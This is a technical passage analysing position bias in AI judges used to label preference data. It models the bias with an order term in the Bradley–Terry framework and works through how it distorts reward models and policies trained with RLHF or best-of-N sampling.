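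Later results still show that very small judges tend to be worse than larger models in the same family. On DevBench, Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 53% of pairs, meaning its verdict changed when the answers were swapped, while the 405B version flipped on 21%. Claude 3 Haiku also flipped far more often than Claude 3 Opus. Among capable judges, larger or newer models do not reliably flip less. Llama 3.3 70B was steadier than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and GPT-4o flipped more often than the older GPT-4 on both sets of tasks. In further tests by Shi and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout flipped on 88% of DevBench pairs, almost always towards the second answer.

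The 2026 measurements fit the belief even less well. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than any PaLM 2 model, yet it flipped more often than the smallest of them. The story pairs were much closer than the Reddit summaries, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is the more biased judge. But it also flipped most often among the models that judged the same stories. In the *BayesJudge* comparison, where all three judges read the same summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much stronger lean than GPT-4o-mini, which was released more than a year earlier.

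Companies rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, so these comparisons mostly test whether newer or more capable models are less biased. Some are, but a developer can't assume that a particular judge is less biased without measuring its bias on the relevant task.

### Why close pairs show more bias

Much of the variation between studies comes from how close the answers are. Let Δ be the quality gap, measured in log-odds and positive if the judge finds the first answer better. Then

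P(judge picks the first answer) = σ(Δ + b)

If a judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being preferred when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0. The quality gap in the answer's favour is their average, about 0.42, and the position bias, b, is half their difference, also about 0.42.

In this model, a constant order term has a large effect on close pairs and almost none on clear ones, where the gap between the answers outweighs it. A first-shown pick rate of 64.3% on even pairs corresponds to a b of 0.59 and a lean of 28.6 points. For a pair where the judge would otherwise prefer one answer 88% of the time (a gap of 2), the same b gives a lean of 12.6 points. For a 98% preference (a gap of 4), the lean is about 2 points.

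Shi and colleagues found, as expected, that every judge's verdicts were most consistent when one model usually beat the other and least consistent when the two won about equally often. On MT-Bench, removing the quality gap from their statistical model of consistency worsened its fit about as much as removing the judge's identity. On DevBench, the judge's identity mattered much more than the quality gap. Answer length hardly mattered on either benchmark.

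But part of this pattern comes from the method. The researchers estimated the quality gap from the same verdicts they used to measure consistency, and counted each flip as half a win for both sides. Frequent flips therefore make two models look evenly matched, whatever their real quality, and a model with a 90% win rate cannot have flips on more than 20% of its pairs. The relationship between closeness in quality and flipping is probably real, but these data exaggerate it.

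Better evidence comes from a 2025 experiment that varied how much information the judge had. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. When the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer, order made little difference. When the researchers removed the passage, Gemini 1.5 went from picking the first answer 51% of the time to about 58%, and Phi-4 went from 51% to about 44%. The questions and answers were the same, so the missing information must have caused the change.

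They also used two sets of English texts in which people had already chosen the better one. WebGPT contains pairs of long answers to open-ended questions. Winning Arguments contains pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and in each pair only one reply succeeded. The judges did not see the original post. Their accuracy in each order gives these approximate first-shown pick rates:

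| Judge | Questions with passage | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 73% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 59% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51% | 65% | 26% |
| Gemini 2 | 51% | 48% | 35% |
| Phi-4 14B | 51% | 64% | 18% |

Labruna and colleagues tested three levels of uncertainty, which is too few to establish their claim that bias grows exponentially with uncertainty. Also, in the most uncertain condition, where both answers were irrelevant, several models often failed to give a valid reply. Four of the five judges favoured the first answer on WebGPT, but all five favoured the second on Winning Arguments. The researchers suggest that models have learned from online debates that the later reply often rebuts the earlier one, but they did not test this.

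### When the favoured position changes with quality

The simple model gives each judge one order term. But a judge may favour the first answer when both are good and the second when both are bad, even if the difference in quality is the same.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, had models choose the stronger of two résumés, or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and paired options from the same level. With résumés, the first-shown pick rates were:

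| Judge | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

The pattern was similar for the colours. A newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, picked the first colour 91% of the time at the highest level of quality, then 16%, 4% and 2% at the lower levels.

An overall average can hide strong position biases that run in opposite directions. Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first answer in half the résumé data and favoured the second even more strongly in the other half. Its first-shown pick rate across all four levels of résumés was 43%, which looks like a mild lean towards the second answer. A developer who checks only the overall rate could conclude that a judge is nearly fair when it is far from fair on almost every pair.

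The size of these leans should be read with some caution. For the colours, Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs where the model had no consistent favourite, which guarantees many flips. But that choice can't explain why the favoured position changed, which happened in every model they tested.

Whether order merely settles ties or overrides real preferences depends partly on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Suppose the quality gap between two answers is 0.2 and the order term, which favours the first answer, is 0.5. At temperature 0, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, so it seems to have no preference between them. At temperature 1, it picks the better answer 67% of the time when that answer comes first and 43% of the time when it comes second. The better answer wins 55% of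 the verdicts over both orders, which makes the preference visible.

At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level of colour quality. With 600 comparisons per pair at temperature 1, a significant preference appeared in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve résumé pairs. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time, a preference that order had completely hidden at temperature 0. Most of the hidden preferences were much weaker, with splits such as 56 to 44, so a judge that chose by position usually missed only a slightly better option.

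When choosing among three colours, GPT-4o-mini always picked the one in the middle position at one level of quality. Shi and colleagues tested judges on a three-answer version of MT-Bench and found that GPT-4o picked the same winner in every order 68% of the time, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so only 34% of the time.

### Judges and voters on one scale

A judge's net lean measures the same thing as the gain from being listed first in a two-candidate race. If a judge picks the first answer in 64.3% of evenly matched pairs, an answer wins 64.3% of the time when listed first and 35.7% when listed second, a difference of 28.6 points. Being listed first adds about 1.5 points in a California local election and just under ten in obscure Texas primaries, an unusually large estimate.

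Comparing the judges with ballot estimates is unfair to the judges, because those estimates include all the voters who already know whom they want. A judge choosing between two nearly identical stories has little besides their order to go on, so it might resemble an undecided voter more than a whole electorate. If one voter in twenty were equally undecided and leaned towards the first name as strongly as the judges do, the first candidate's share would rise by about 1.4 points, close to the California figure.

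AI judges most resemble low-information voters in how competing reasons weaken the effect of order. A party label nearly removes the effect of ballot order for major-party candidates, and a passage containing the answer nearly removes the effect of answer order for most judges. However, unlike a voter facing two unknown names, a judge usually has both answers in full. It often still lacks a strong reason to prefer either one, and giving it more to read may not supply that reason.

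A bigger difference between AI judges and voters is the direction of the bias. When ballot order has a clear effect on voters, it usually favours the first name. AI judges favour the first or second answer depending on the model, the task and the quality of the options, so a correction for their bias cannot assume a first-place advantage. Yin and colleagues believe that no such reversal with quality is known in people, but Miller and Krosnick's account of voters predicts something similar. If voters can think only of reasons against the candidates, the last name should gain. It is unknown whether a similar process occurs inside language models.

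A single judge can label an entire dataset, with no others to offset its bias, and this is the difference that matters most for training. Using several judges may not help much if they share the same bias. Zhang and colleagues expect opposing biases to cancel when judges are combined, but all three of their judges favoured the second summary, as all five did on Winning Arguments.

### How often answers are close

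Near-identical pairs are hard to judge, and the same judge would show much less position bias on a dataset full of clear winners. The overall effect therefore depends on how many close pairs the dataset contains. Developers often have one model write both answers, which should tend to make them closer in quality than answers from two different models.

Direct evidence on this is scarce. The closest is from WebGPT, whose answers come from versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions by browsing the web. Of its 19,578 comparisons, Labruna and colleagues kept the 14,346 in which the human scores differed and dropped the other 27% as ties. In the news summaries that Zhang and colleagues used, which came from 16 systems, about 15% of human judgements were ties. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only suggestive because the two projects defined ties differently.

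An AI judge may also prefer one of two answers that humans scored equally. Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality, and the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges still gave almost the same verdict every time on 14 of the 29 pairs. On the other 15, nearly a quarter of verdicts went against the majority.

As a rough illustration, suppose 27% of pairs are evenly matched, the judge has a lean of 28.6 points on them, and order makes no difference to the rest. The lean across the whole dataset would be about 8 points, and the first-shown pick rate about 54%. The largest PaLM 2 judge had twice that lean on ordinary pairs of Reddit summaries, many of which came from different policies. Developers can reduce the number of close pairs by keeping only answers with very different scores, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. But as a policy improves, its answers may become more uniformly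 good, which would make a larger share of the remaining comparisons close.

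## What a reward model learns from order-biased labels

A reward model's input does not include the order in which the judge saw the responses, so training attributes any order effect to the quality of the text. The resulting distortion in the scores depends on how strongly the judge favors one position and how the developers ordered the responses in each pair.

### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

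The order term b is older than AI judges. The statisticians R. R. Davidson and R. J. Beaver added one to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply it to AI judges, with a separate term for each judge. If the quality gap in favour of answer y1 over answer y2 is Δ, the log-odds that y1 wins are

Δ + b, if y1 comes first

Δ − b, if y1 comes second

Suppose a judge slightly prefers y1 (Δ = 0.4) and picks the first of two equally good answers 64.3% of the time (b = 0.59). Then the judge picks y1 73% of the time when it is shown first and 45% of the time when it is shown second. A developer who asks the judge only once, with y1 shown second, has a 55% chance of getting a label that contradicts the judge's preference.

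### When order is unrelated to the answers

Now suppose the developers put each pair in a random order, so that y1 comes first half the time. The average label in favour of y1 is

½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)]

In the example, this comes to 59.1%, while the same judge without an order term would choose y1 59.9% of the time. Two equally good answers still get 50% each, so no answer gains from its position on average. Cai and colleagues prove that the average label always favours the answer the judge prefers, but by a smaller margin than without the order term.

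The margin shrinks because of the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle, at even odds. On a close pair, a judge with no order term is on the steep part, where a small difference in quality changes the verdict most. An order term moves the judge to a flatter part of the curve in both orders, upwards in one and downwards in the other. For small gaps, the log-odds of the average label are roughly Δ multiplied by

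4σ(b)(1 − σ(b))

The factor is the same whether the judge leans towards the first answer or the second. A smaller factor also means a developer needs more labels, because a weaker signal is harder to detect among chance variation. If the training data don't record the order, the number needed for a given precision on close pairs grows as one over the square of the factor.

| Judge picks the first of two equal answers | Order term (b) | Share of a small gap that remains | Labels for the same precision |
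|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.02 times as many |
| 64.3% | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.2 times as many |
| 82.3% | 1.54 | 0.58 | 2.9 times as many |

Random order therefore makes this a small problem for most judges. Among the three judges that Zhang and colleagues tested on news summaries, the factor is about 0.99 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a developer would need several hundred times as many labels to learn the same thing about close pairs.

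Clear preferences shrink much less in proportion. With b at 0.59, a gap of 4 becomes 3.84, and no gap loses more than about 0.17. Because gaps of different sizes shrink by different proportions, no set of scores can reproduce the average labels exactly. Suppose answer A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. For a judge with b at 1.54, the average labels have log-odds of 0.61, 0.61 and 1.34. The first two add up to only 1.22, but the Bradley–Terry model requires them to add up to the third, so it can only fit the labels approximately.

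Cai and colleagues point out that the resulting error may be small. When b is small, the reward model learns roughly the correct scores multiplied by a constant. Multiplying all rewards by 0.92 has the same effect on policy training as raising the penalty strength β by about 9%, so a developer can compensate by tuning β, although tuning can't recover the lost precision.

The formula describes a judge whose verdicts vary from one call to the next. At temperature 0, position alone decides any pair whose gap is smaller than the order term, so the average label is exactly 50%, no matter how many times developers repeat the question. Developers can retain some of the preference by using the judge's probabilities as soft labels, as Lee and colleagues did.

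### Uneven weakening

Shrinking all reward gaps equally is fairly harmless, but a judge's order bias isn't always equally strong across subjects. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to choose between products based on advertisements, and between scientific papers based on abstracts. In each pair, a person wrote one text and an AI model wrote the other, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. Llama 3 70B picked the first option 83% of the time for products and 63% of the time for papers.

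If the pairs are treated as roughly even, the judge's labels would keep 56% of a small gap between products and 93% of the same gap between papers. A reward model trained on both would learn a preference about two-thirds larger between papers than between products, although the judge's preferences were equally strong. A policy trained on the reward model's scores would change more when writing abstracts than when writing advertisements. The same could happen between languages, or between easy and difficult questions.

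The direction of the order effect can also differ between subjects. Llama 3 8B picked the first option 63% of the time for products and 17% for papers. Opposite biases don't cancel out in the reward model, because each one weakens the labels for its own subject.

An order bias that varies with quality, as in Yin and colleagues' résumé test, also weakens the training signal more for some pairs than for others. If a judge always picks the first of two excellent answers, its labels provide no information about which is better, and that is what a developer whose policy is already good most wants to know.

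Laurito and colleagues give a worked example of how much a strong position bias can hide. A judge picks the first option automatically in 80% of comparisons and considers the content in the other 20%, where it chooses the AI-written text 90% of the time. With balanced order, the AI-written text wins half of the automatic choices and nine-tenths of the rest:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

A true preference of 90% therefore appears as 58%, and the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.32. Laurito and colleagues did not correct for this, so their results probably underestimate how much the judges with the strongest position bias prefer AI-written text.

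This example assumes a different kind of judge from the order-term model, but the results are similar here. The automatic judge would pick the first option 90% of the time overall, and an order term large enough to produce that rate would turn the same 90% preference into about 60%. The results diverge when one text is much better, because the automatic judge never favours a text more than 60% of the time, while a large enough quality gap overcomes an order term. Most judges flip less on clear pairs, which fits the order-term model better.

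### When order follows a feature of the answers

Suppose the developers are comparing a new model with an old one, and the new model's answer comes first in a share q of the pairs. If the two answers are equally good, the new one wins with probability σ(b) from first place and 1 − σ(b) from second place. Its overall chance of winning is

qσ(b) + (1 − q)(1 − σ(b)) = ½ + (2q − 1)(σ(b) − ½)

If q is 50%, the second term disappears and each model's answers win half the time. At any other value, one model's answers win more than half the time for a reason unrelated to quality. The reward model then learns to give a higher score to whatever distinguishes the winning model's answers, such as their length, tone or formatting. The table shows the size of this false reward in log-odds.

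| Answers with the feature come first | Judge picks first 55% of the time | 64.3% | 82.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| 75% of pairs | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 60% of pairs | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

When order is random, the judge in the first column shrinks a small reward gap by only 1%. If the new model always comes first, the same judge produces a false reward of 0.20, which is enough to score the new model's answer above a slightly better answer from the old one. If the judge favours the second position instead, the false reward becomes a penalty on the new model's style.

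When q is 100%, the log-odds are Δ + b for every pair, whatever its quality gap. These labels fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with a bonus of b for the new model. A judge with no order bias who liked the new model's style by that amount would produce the same labels, so a good fit doesn't rule out order bias. If these were the only comparisons, recording the order wouldn't help, because the order would always match the source. Cai and colleagues give the general condition for separating order bias from a preference for the new model's style. In practice, meeting it requires some comparisons in which the order is reversed.

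California's old ballots, which listed incumbents first, posed the same difficulty. More data makes it worse in one respect, because a reward model trained on a larger dataset learns the false preference more reliably. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and one kind of answer comes first in 60% of pairs, that kind will win 51% of the time. This is hard to distinguish from chance in a thousand labels but obvious in a million.

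The false reward can also exceed b when there are more than two kinds of answer. Suppose 20 equally good models supply the answers, each pair of models is compared equally often, and a script always orders the answers alphabetically by model name. The first model on the list then comes first in every comparison, and the last model always comes second. The Bradley–Terry model gives these two models scores about 1.9b apart, or 0.38 if the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Sorting answers by length has a similar effect, and the scores rise or fall steadily from the shortest answers to the longest.

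The error is worse if developers compare each version of a model only with the version before it and always put the newer one first, because every step adds b. Version six then scores 5b higher than version one, or a full point for the same judge, even if all six versions are equally good.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes as a hypothesis to test that stressful working conditions could change which answers human raters prefer. If these changes are independent and vary around a stable preference, they behave like noise and fade as labels accumulate. If they persistently favour one kind of answer, the reward model learns them. Even when answer order is randomised, order effects don't fade completely, because collecting more labels removes the chance variation but does not restore the reward gaps to their original size.

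### How order becomes tied to content

Ordinary programming habits can produce confounded order. A script might always put the new model's answer in slot A and the baseline's in slot B, or read the answers from a file sorted by source, length or score. Relabeling an existing dataset carries a particular risk because records usually list the preferred answer before the rejected one. If the script copies that order into the judge's prompt, the old winner always comes first, and the new labels partly reproduce the old ones.

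An experiment in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) suggests how large the order effect can be. The AI judge agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the answer they had chosen came first, and 69.3% when it came second. The judge therefore leaned slightly towards the second answer, picking the first about 47% of the time overall. Because order follows human preference in this case, it exaggerates or understates a real preference instead of creating a new one. The change in agreement could still mislead a developer into thinking that one judge or prompt was better than another.

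Documented cases in public datasets are rare. The clearest is PandaLM, a set of human-labelled comparisons among the answers of five language models. Cai and colleagues describe its original display order as one-sided, so anyone who used that order with a biased judge would have given some models an advantage. Their main results avoid this problem because they showed the answers to their AI judges in both orders.

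Most preference datasets don't record the display order, so researchers can't check them for confounding. The rarity of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that confounding is rare.

Test sets can also have correct answers unevenly split between the two positions. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares results for several judges with the answers in their original order and with every pair reversed. One judge with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 29.6% on one benchmark in one order and 75.8% in the other. If half the correct answers had originally come first, reversing every pair would have made little difference. The 46-point change implies that at least roughly three-quarters of them were in the same position.

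Such a test set can also hide what a model has learned. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that reads two replies and predicts which one people prefer. Its measured accuracy was 94.9%, but the preferred reply came first in every test pair. On 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator favoured the first reply even when the two were swapped. Averaging its scores over both orders reduced accuracy to 64.7%.

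An earlier version of that paper reported that accuracy rose from 83.3% after one pass through the training data to 95.2% after two, then fell to 62.4% by the fifth, and credited the peak to the learning-rate schedule. The later version shows that accuracy averaged over both orders rose only from 63.7% to 65.3% and had no peak. The earlier rise and fall came from a bias towards the first reply that grew and then disappeared. Unlike a standard reward model, this evaluator takes both replies as input, but developers could make the same mistake when selecting any AI judge with a test that always puts the better reply in the same position.

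### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers have often trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, usually by reversing some at random. This resembles balanced order more than confounded order. Reversing a fraction ε of labels multiplies a small gap between two answers by 1 − 2ε. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 64.3% of the time therefore weakens the signal from close pairs about as much as 4% random reversals would, and a judge that does so 82.3% of the time weakens it about as much as 21% would. Order effects are milder than random reversals overall because they rarely change the verdict on clear pairs.

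Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. When two answers are of similar quality, that much noise weakens the preference signal in the labels as much as a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 89% of the time. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as expected if random errors make a reward model less confident but leave most of its rankings intact.

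Shen and colleagues understate the loss in their own results when they conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. A model whose accuracy falls by a tenth, from 70% to 63%, has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, which is right half the time. Accuracy also measures only which answer gets the higher score. Policy training also uses the size of the difference between scores, which shrank.

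*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results about reward models in general. In a small test with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the better one, the standard loss gave 89.8% accuracy with clean labels. Accuracy fell to 80.8% when 10% of labels were wrong and to 66.2% when 30% were. The network made a hundred passes over 10,000 pairs, so it may have memorised many of the errors. Robustness to noise therefore depends on the training setup as well as on the labels.

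Their language model results, which are closer to those of Shen and colleagues, come from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on two datasets. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with reference answers. Reversing 30% of labels reduced the win rate from 84.5% to 81.5% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 57.0% on the other. If order effects act like random errors, as when answer order is random and the judge moderately favors one position, these results suggest that they reduce performance only modestly.

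Nishimori and colleagues also tested loss functions that handle wrong labels better. The standard loss grows without limit as the reward model becomes more confident in the answer that a label marks as the loser, so wrong labels can have a lot of influence. With a symmetric loss, the values for a label and its reverse always add up to a constant, so random errors don't change which reward model has the lowest expected loss. With one such loss, 30% errors reduced the win rate on the second dataset only from 63.3% to 62.8%.

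In one of their theoretical results, Nishimori and colleagues argue that errors that are more common in one direction are equivalent to even ones in reward modelling, because a reward model's prediction changes sign when the two answers swap places. Position bias causes uneven errors of this kind, since a judge that leans towards the first answer more often gives it an undeserved win. The equivalence holds when position is unrelated to content, but fails for confounded order. If two models are equally good and one always comes first, a judge that picks the first answer 55% of the time gives that model 55% of the wins. No rate of random errors can produce that result, because randomly reversing a 50–50 split leaves it at 50–50.

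The paper acknowledges as a limitation that its analysis assumes errors don't depend on the particular answers. It notes that real annotators make more mistakes when the answers are similar, and judges with an order term do the same. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of unlimited data. Symmetric losses recover the ranking of answers but not the sizes of the reward gaps.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses a known error rate, ε, to correct the loss. The method subtracts a share of the loss for the reversed label, then divides by 1 − 2ε to restore the original scale. On average, this gives the same loss as clean labels. But order effects don't have a single error rate. For a judge at 82.3%, the equivalent rate is about 21% on the closest pairs and 2% on pairs with a gap of 4, so one correction for the whole dataset would be wrong for most of it. The benefit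 is also uncertain for purely random errors. Chowdhury and colleagues found that their method outperformed ordinary DPO, but Nishimori and colleagues found no improvement when they gave it the true error rate.

A more recent experiment includes errors that its designers call systematic. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on labels that ran from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). They tested two kinds of corruption and measured average accuracy on a standard benchmark:

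| Share of labels corrupted | Replaced at random | Shifted by one level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

In the "systematic shift" experiment, moving every label by one level did no measurable harm. This is weak evidence that reward models can tolerate a consistent bias such as confounded order, because each shift went up or down with equal probability, so the errors had no overall direction. A one-level shift also can't reverse a verdict, since the weakest preference for one answer becomes at worst a tie. Confounded order pushes labels the same way every time and can reverse close ones.

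### Tests with order itself

The closest direct test comes from Cai and colleagues, who collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges on three sets of comparisons, each shown in both orders. They built a one-sided dataset from the five judges that changed their verdicts most often when the order was swapped, keeping every verdict in which a pair of models appeared in a chosen order but only 5% of those in the opposite order. They then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the models and checked how well the scores predicted human preferences in separate data.

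Scores that ignored order predicted human preferences worse when the display was one-sided than when it was balanced. They did even worse when the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content. Fits that included an order term for each judge stayed stable in both cases. These fits also did better in simulations where one item of each pair came first 75% of the time.

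This supports the main prediction about confounded order, since the answers and judges stayed the same and mostly the arrangement changed. But the fits gave one score to each of at most 20 models, while a neural reward model scores individual texts and has to learn from their wording which answers tended to come first.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) measures how many training signals a change of order could affect. Its judges score one answer at a time by choosing from a list of possible scores with descriptions, so the order that can vary is that of the list. The researchers ranked several answers to each prompt with the list in a fixed order, then again with its order balanced. Even with the least biased judge, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Many of these changes probably involved answers of nearly equal quality, where a small difference is enough to alter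 the ranking. The paper recommends studying how such changes affect model training but doesn't measure this effect in the comparison.

No published experiment appears to have trained neural reward models or policies on the same comparisons with both fixed-order and balanced-order labels. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could collect pairs of answers from two models, have one judge compare each pair in both orders, and build three sets of labels. One set would always put the first model's answer first, another would always put the second model's answer first, and the third would use a random order. They would then train a reward model on each set and compare the average score gap between the two models' answers across the three reward models.

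The order-term model predicts that the gap will differ by 2b between the two fixed arrangements, or 0.40 for a judge at 55%, and that the random arrangement will fall roughly in the middle. The real difference could be smaller if the two models write so similarly that the reward model can't tell their answers apart. The judge's lean would then act mostly as noise, even with a fixed order. The lean could also be more harmful than the average suggests if the reward model attached the bonus to a simple feature such as length, because long answers from any source would then score higher.

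## How policy training enlarges a small reward error

If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and answers with a certain feature always come first, that feature can gain a false reward of 0.20. This error is small next to real quality gaps of 1 or 2, but policy training in effect divides every reward by the penalty strength β, which is often 0.1 or less. At β = 0.1, the error can shift the log-odds of the feature in the policy's answers by 2.

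### The solution of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy that maximises it comes from multiplying the starting model's probability of each answer, π₀(y), by exp(r(y)/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the total before rescaling. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

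β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The choice of π doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The same solution applies to DPO.

If the reward model adds a false reward δ to every answer with some feature, the error multiplies the odds that the trained policy's answer has that feature by exp(δ/β). If 10% of the starting model's answers end with a summary, the odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. With δ = 0.20 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds rise to 0.82, so about 45% of the trained policy's answers end with a summary. If answers with summaries came first in 60% of pairs instead of all of them, δ would be about 0.04. The multiplier would then be about 1.5, and the share would rise to 14%.

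The table shows what share of answers end up with a feature that 10% have at the start. The last column is for a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 64.3% of the time, when the answer with the feature always comes first.

| Penalty strength (β) | δ = 0.04 | δ = 0.20 | δ = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 45% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 45% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

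Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to their hypothesis about stressed raters. If stress moved the raters' preference between two answers from 50% to 53%, the reward gap would change by about 0.12. At β = 0.1, the odds would change by a factor of 3.3.

### Why real training may move less or more

These numbers depend on three assumptions, each of which can fail: rewards are in log-odds units, training reaches its optimum, and answers with and without the feature are otherwise equally good.

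A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss produces scores in log-odds, but developers can rescale them before policy training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Readers can therefore infer little from a published value of β about how strongly a policy will respond unless they also know the scale of the rewards.

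Training may also never reach the optimum. If the scores of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has an average score ten standard deviations higher. The starting model would almost never write such answers, so training is unlikely to find them. A run that stops early behaves roughly as if β were larger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that the actual change depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how the reward varies across answers. The formula also doesn't describe how the policy changes on the way to the optimum. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

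Real quality differences can offset the error. Suppose summaries make answers worse, lowering the correct reward by 0.5. Training on correct rewards at β = 0.1 would cut the share of answers with summaries from 10% to 0.07%. Adding a false reward of 0.20 would leave the share at 0.55%. The odds of a summary would be 7.4 times higher than with correct rewards, but this is hardly a problem. A false reward does the most damage to features that make little real difference to quality, such as a habit of phrasing, because little else in the reward offsets it.

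The policy can also move further than the formula predicts, because the labels only determine the reward for answers like the ones the judge compared. If the reward model learned to give the bonus for length, the policy might write answers longer than any in the data and receive a bonus above 0.20.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

A behaviour doesn't need to earn a reward itself to spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition for when training makes a behaviour more common. Their β multiplies the reward, so it has to be replaced by 1/β here. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. At the optimum, the change in how often the behaviour occurs is

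Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers to the prompt. It is positive if answers with the behaviour have a higher average exp(r/β) than answers without it. If a reward error gives longer answers higher scores, and longer answers contain more lists, training can make lists more common too.

With weak training (a large β), the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × (difference in average reward) / β

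where p is the behaviour's starting frequency. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model shows the behaviour half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 takes a behaviour from 10% to 45%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. False rewards therefore mostly change habits that the starting model already has.

When training is stronger, average scores are not enough to predict which answers will become more common, because exp(r/β) gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose answers that agree with the user always score 1, while nine in ten answers that correct the user score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If half of the starting model's answers agree, weaker training at β = 5 raises agreement to 51%, but stronger training at β = 1 cuts it to 15%, because the few corrections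 that score 5 get most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues use this kind of example to show that the direction of change can reverse as training gets stronger. A developer who tests for a false reward by comparing average scores could therefore predict the wrong direction.

A feature's relationship to real quality can also change after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and finds that the spurious part contributes an extra factor to the trained policy. If good answers in the preference data share a feature that good answers in later use lack, training can favour the feature at the expense of quality. In the paper's small example, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward predicted acceptability well in the training data.

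### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy at all. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top-scoring one. A false reward affects this choice too. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in a behaviour's frequency is

N · Cov( g, U^(N−1) )

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Unlike the formula for policy training, this one doesn't assume that any training has reached its optimum.

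A small reward error matters more when the answers are close in quality, just as ballot order changes the winner only in close races. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good, any false reward decides the choice, even one of 0.001. If that reward favors a feature found in 10% of answers, the chosen answer has the feature whenever at least one sample does, which is 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with sixteen. But if the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a false reward of 0.20 raises the feature's share of chosen answers to only about 12% with four samples and 14% with sixteen.

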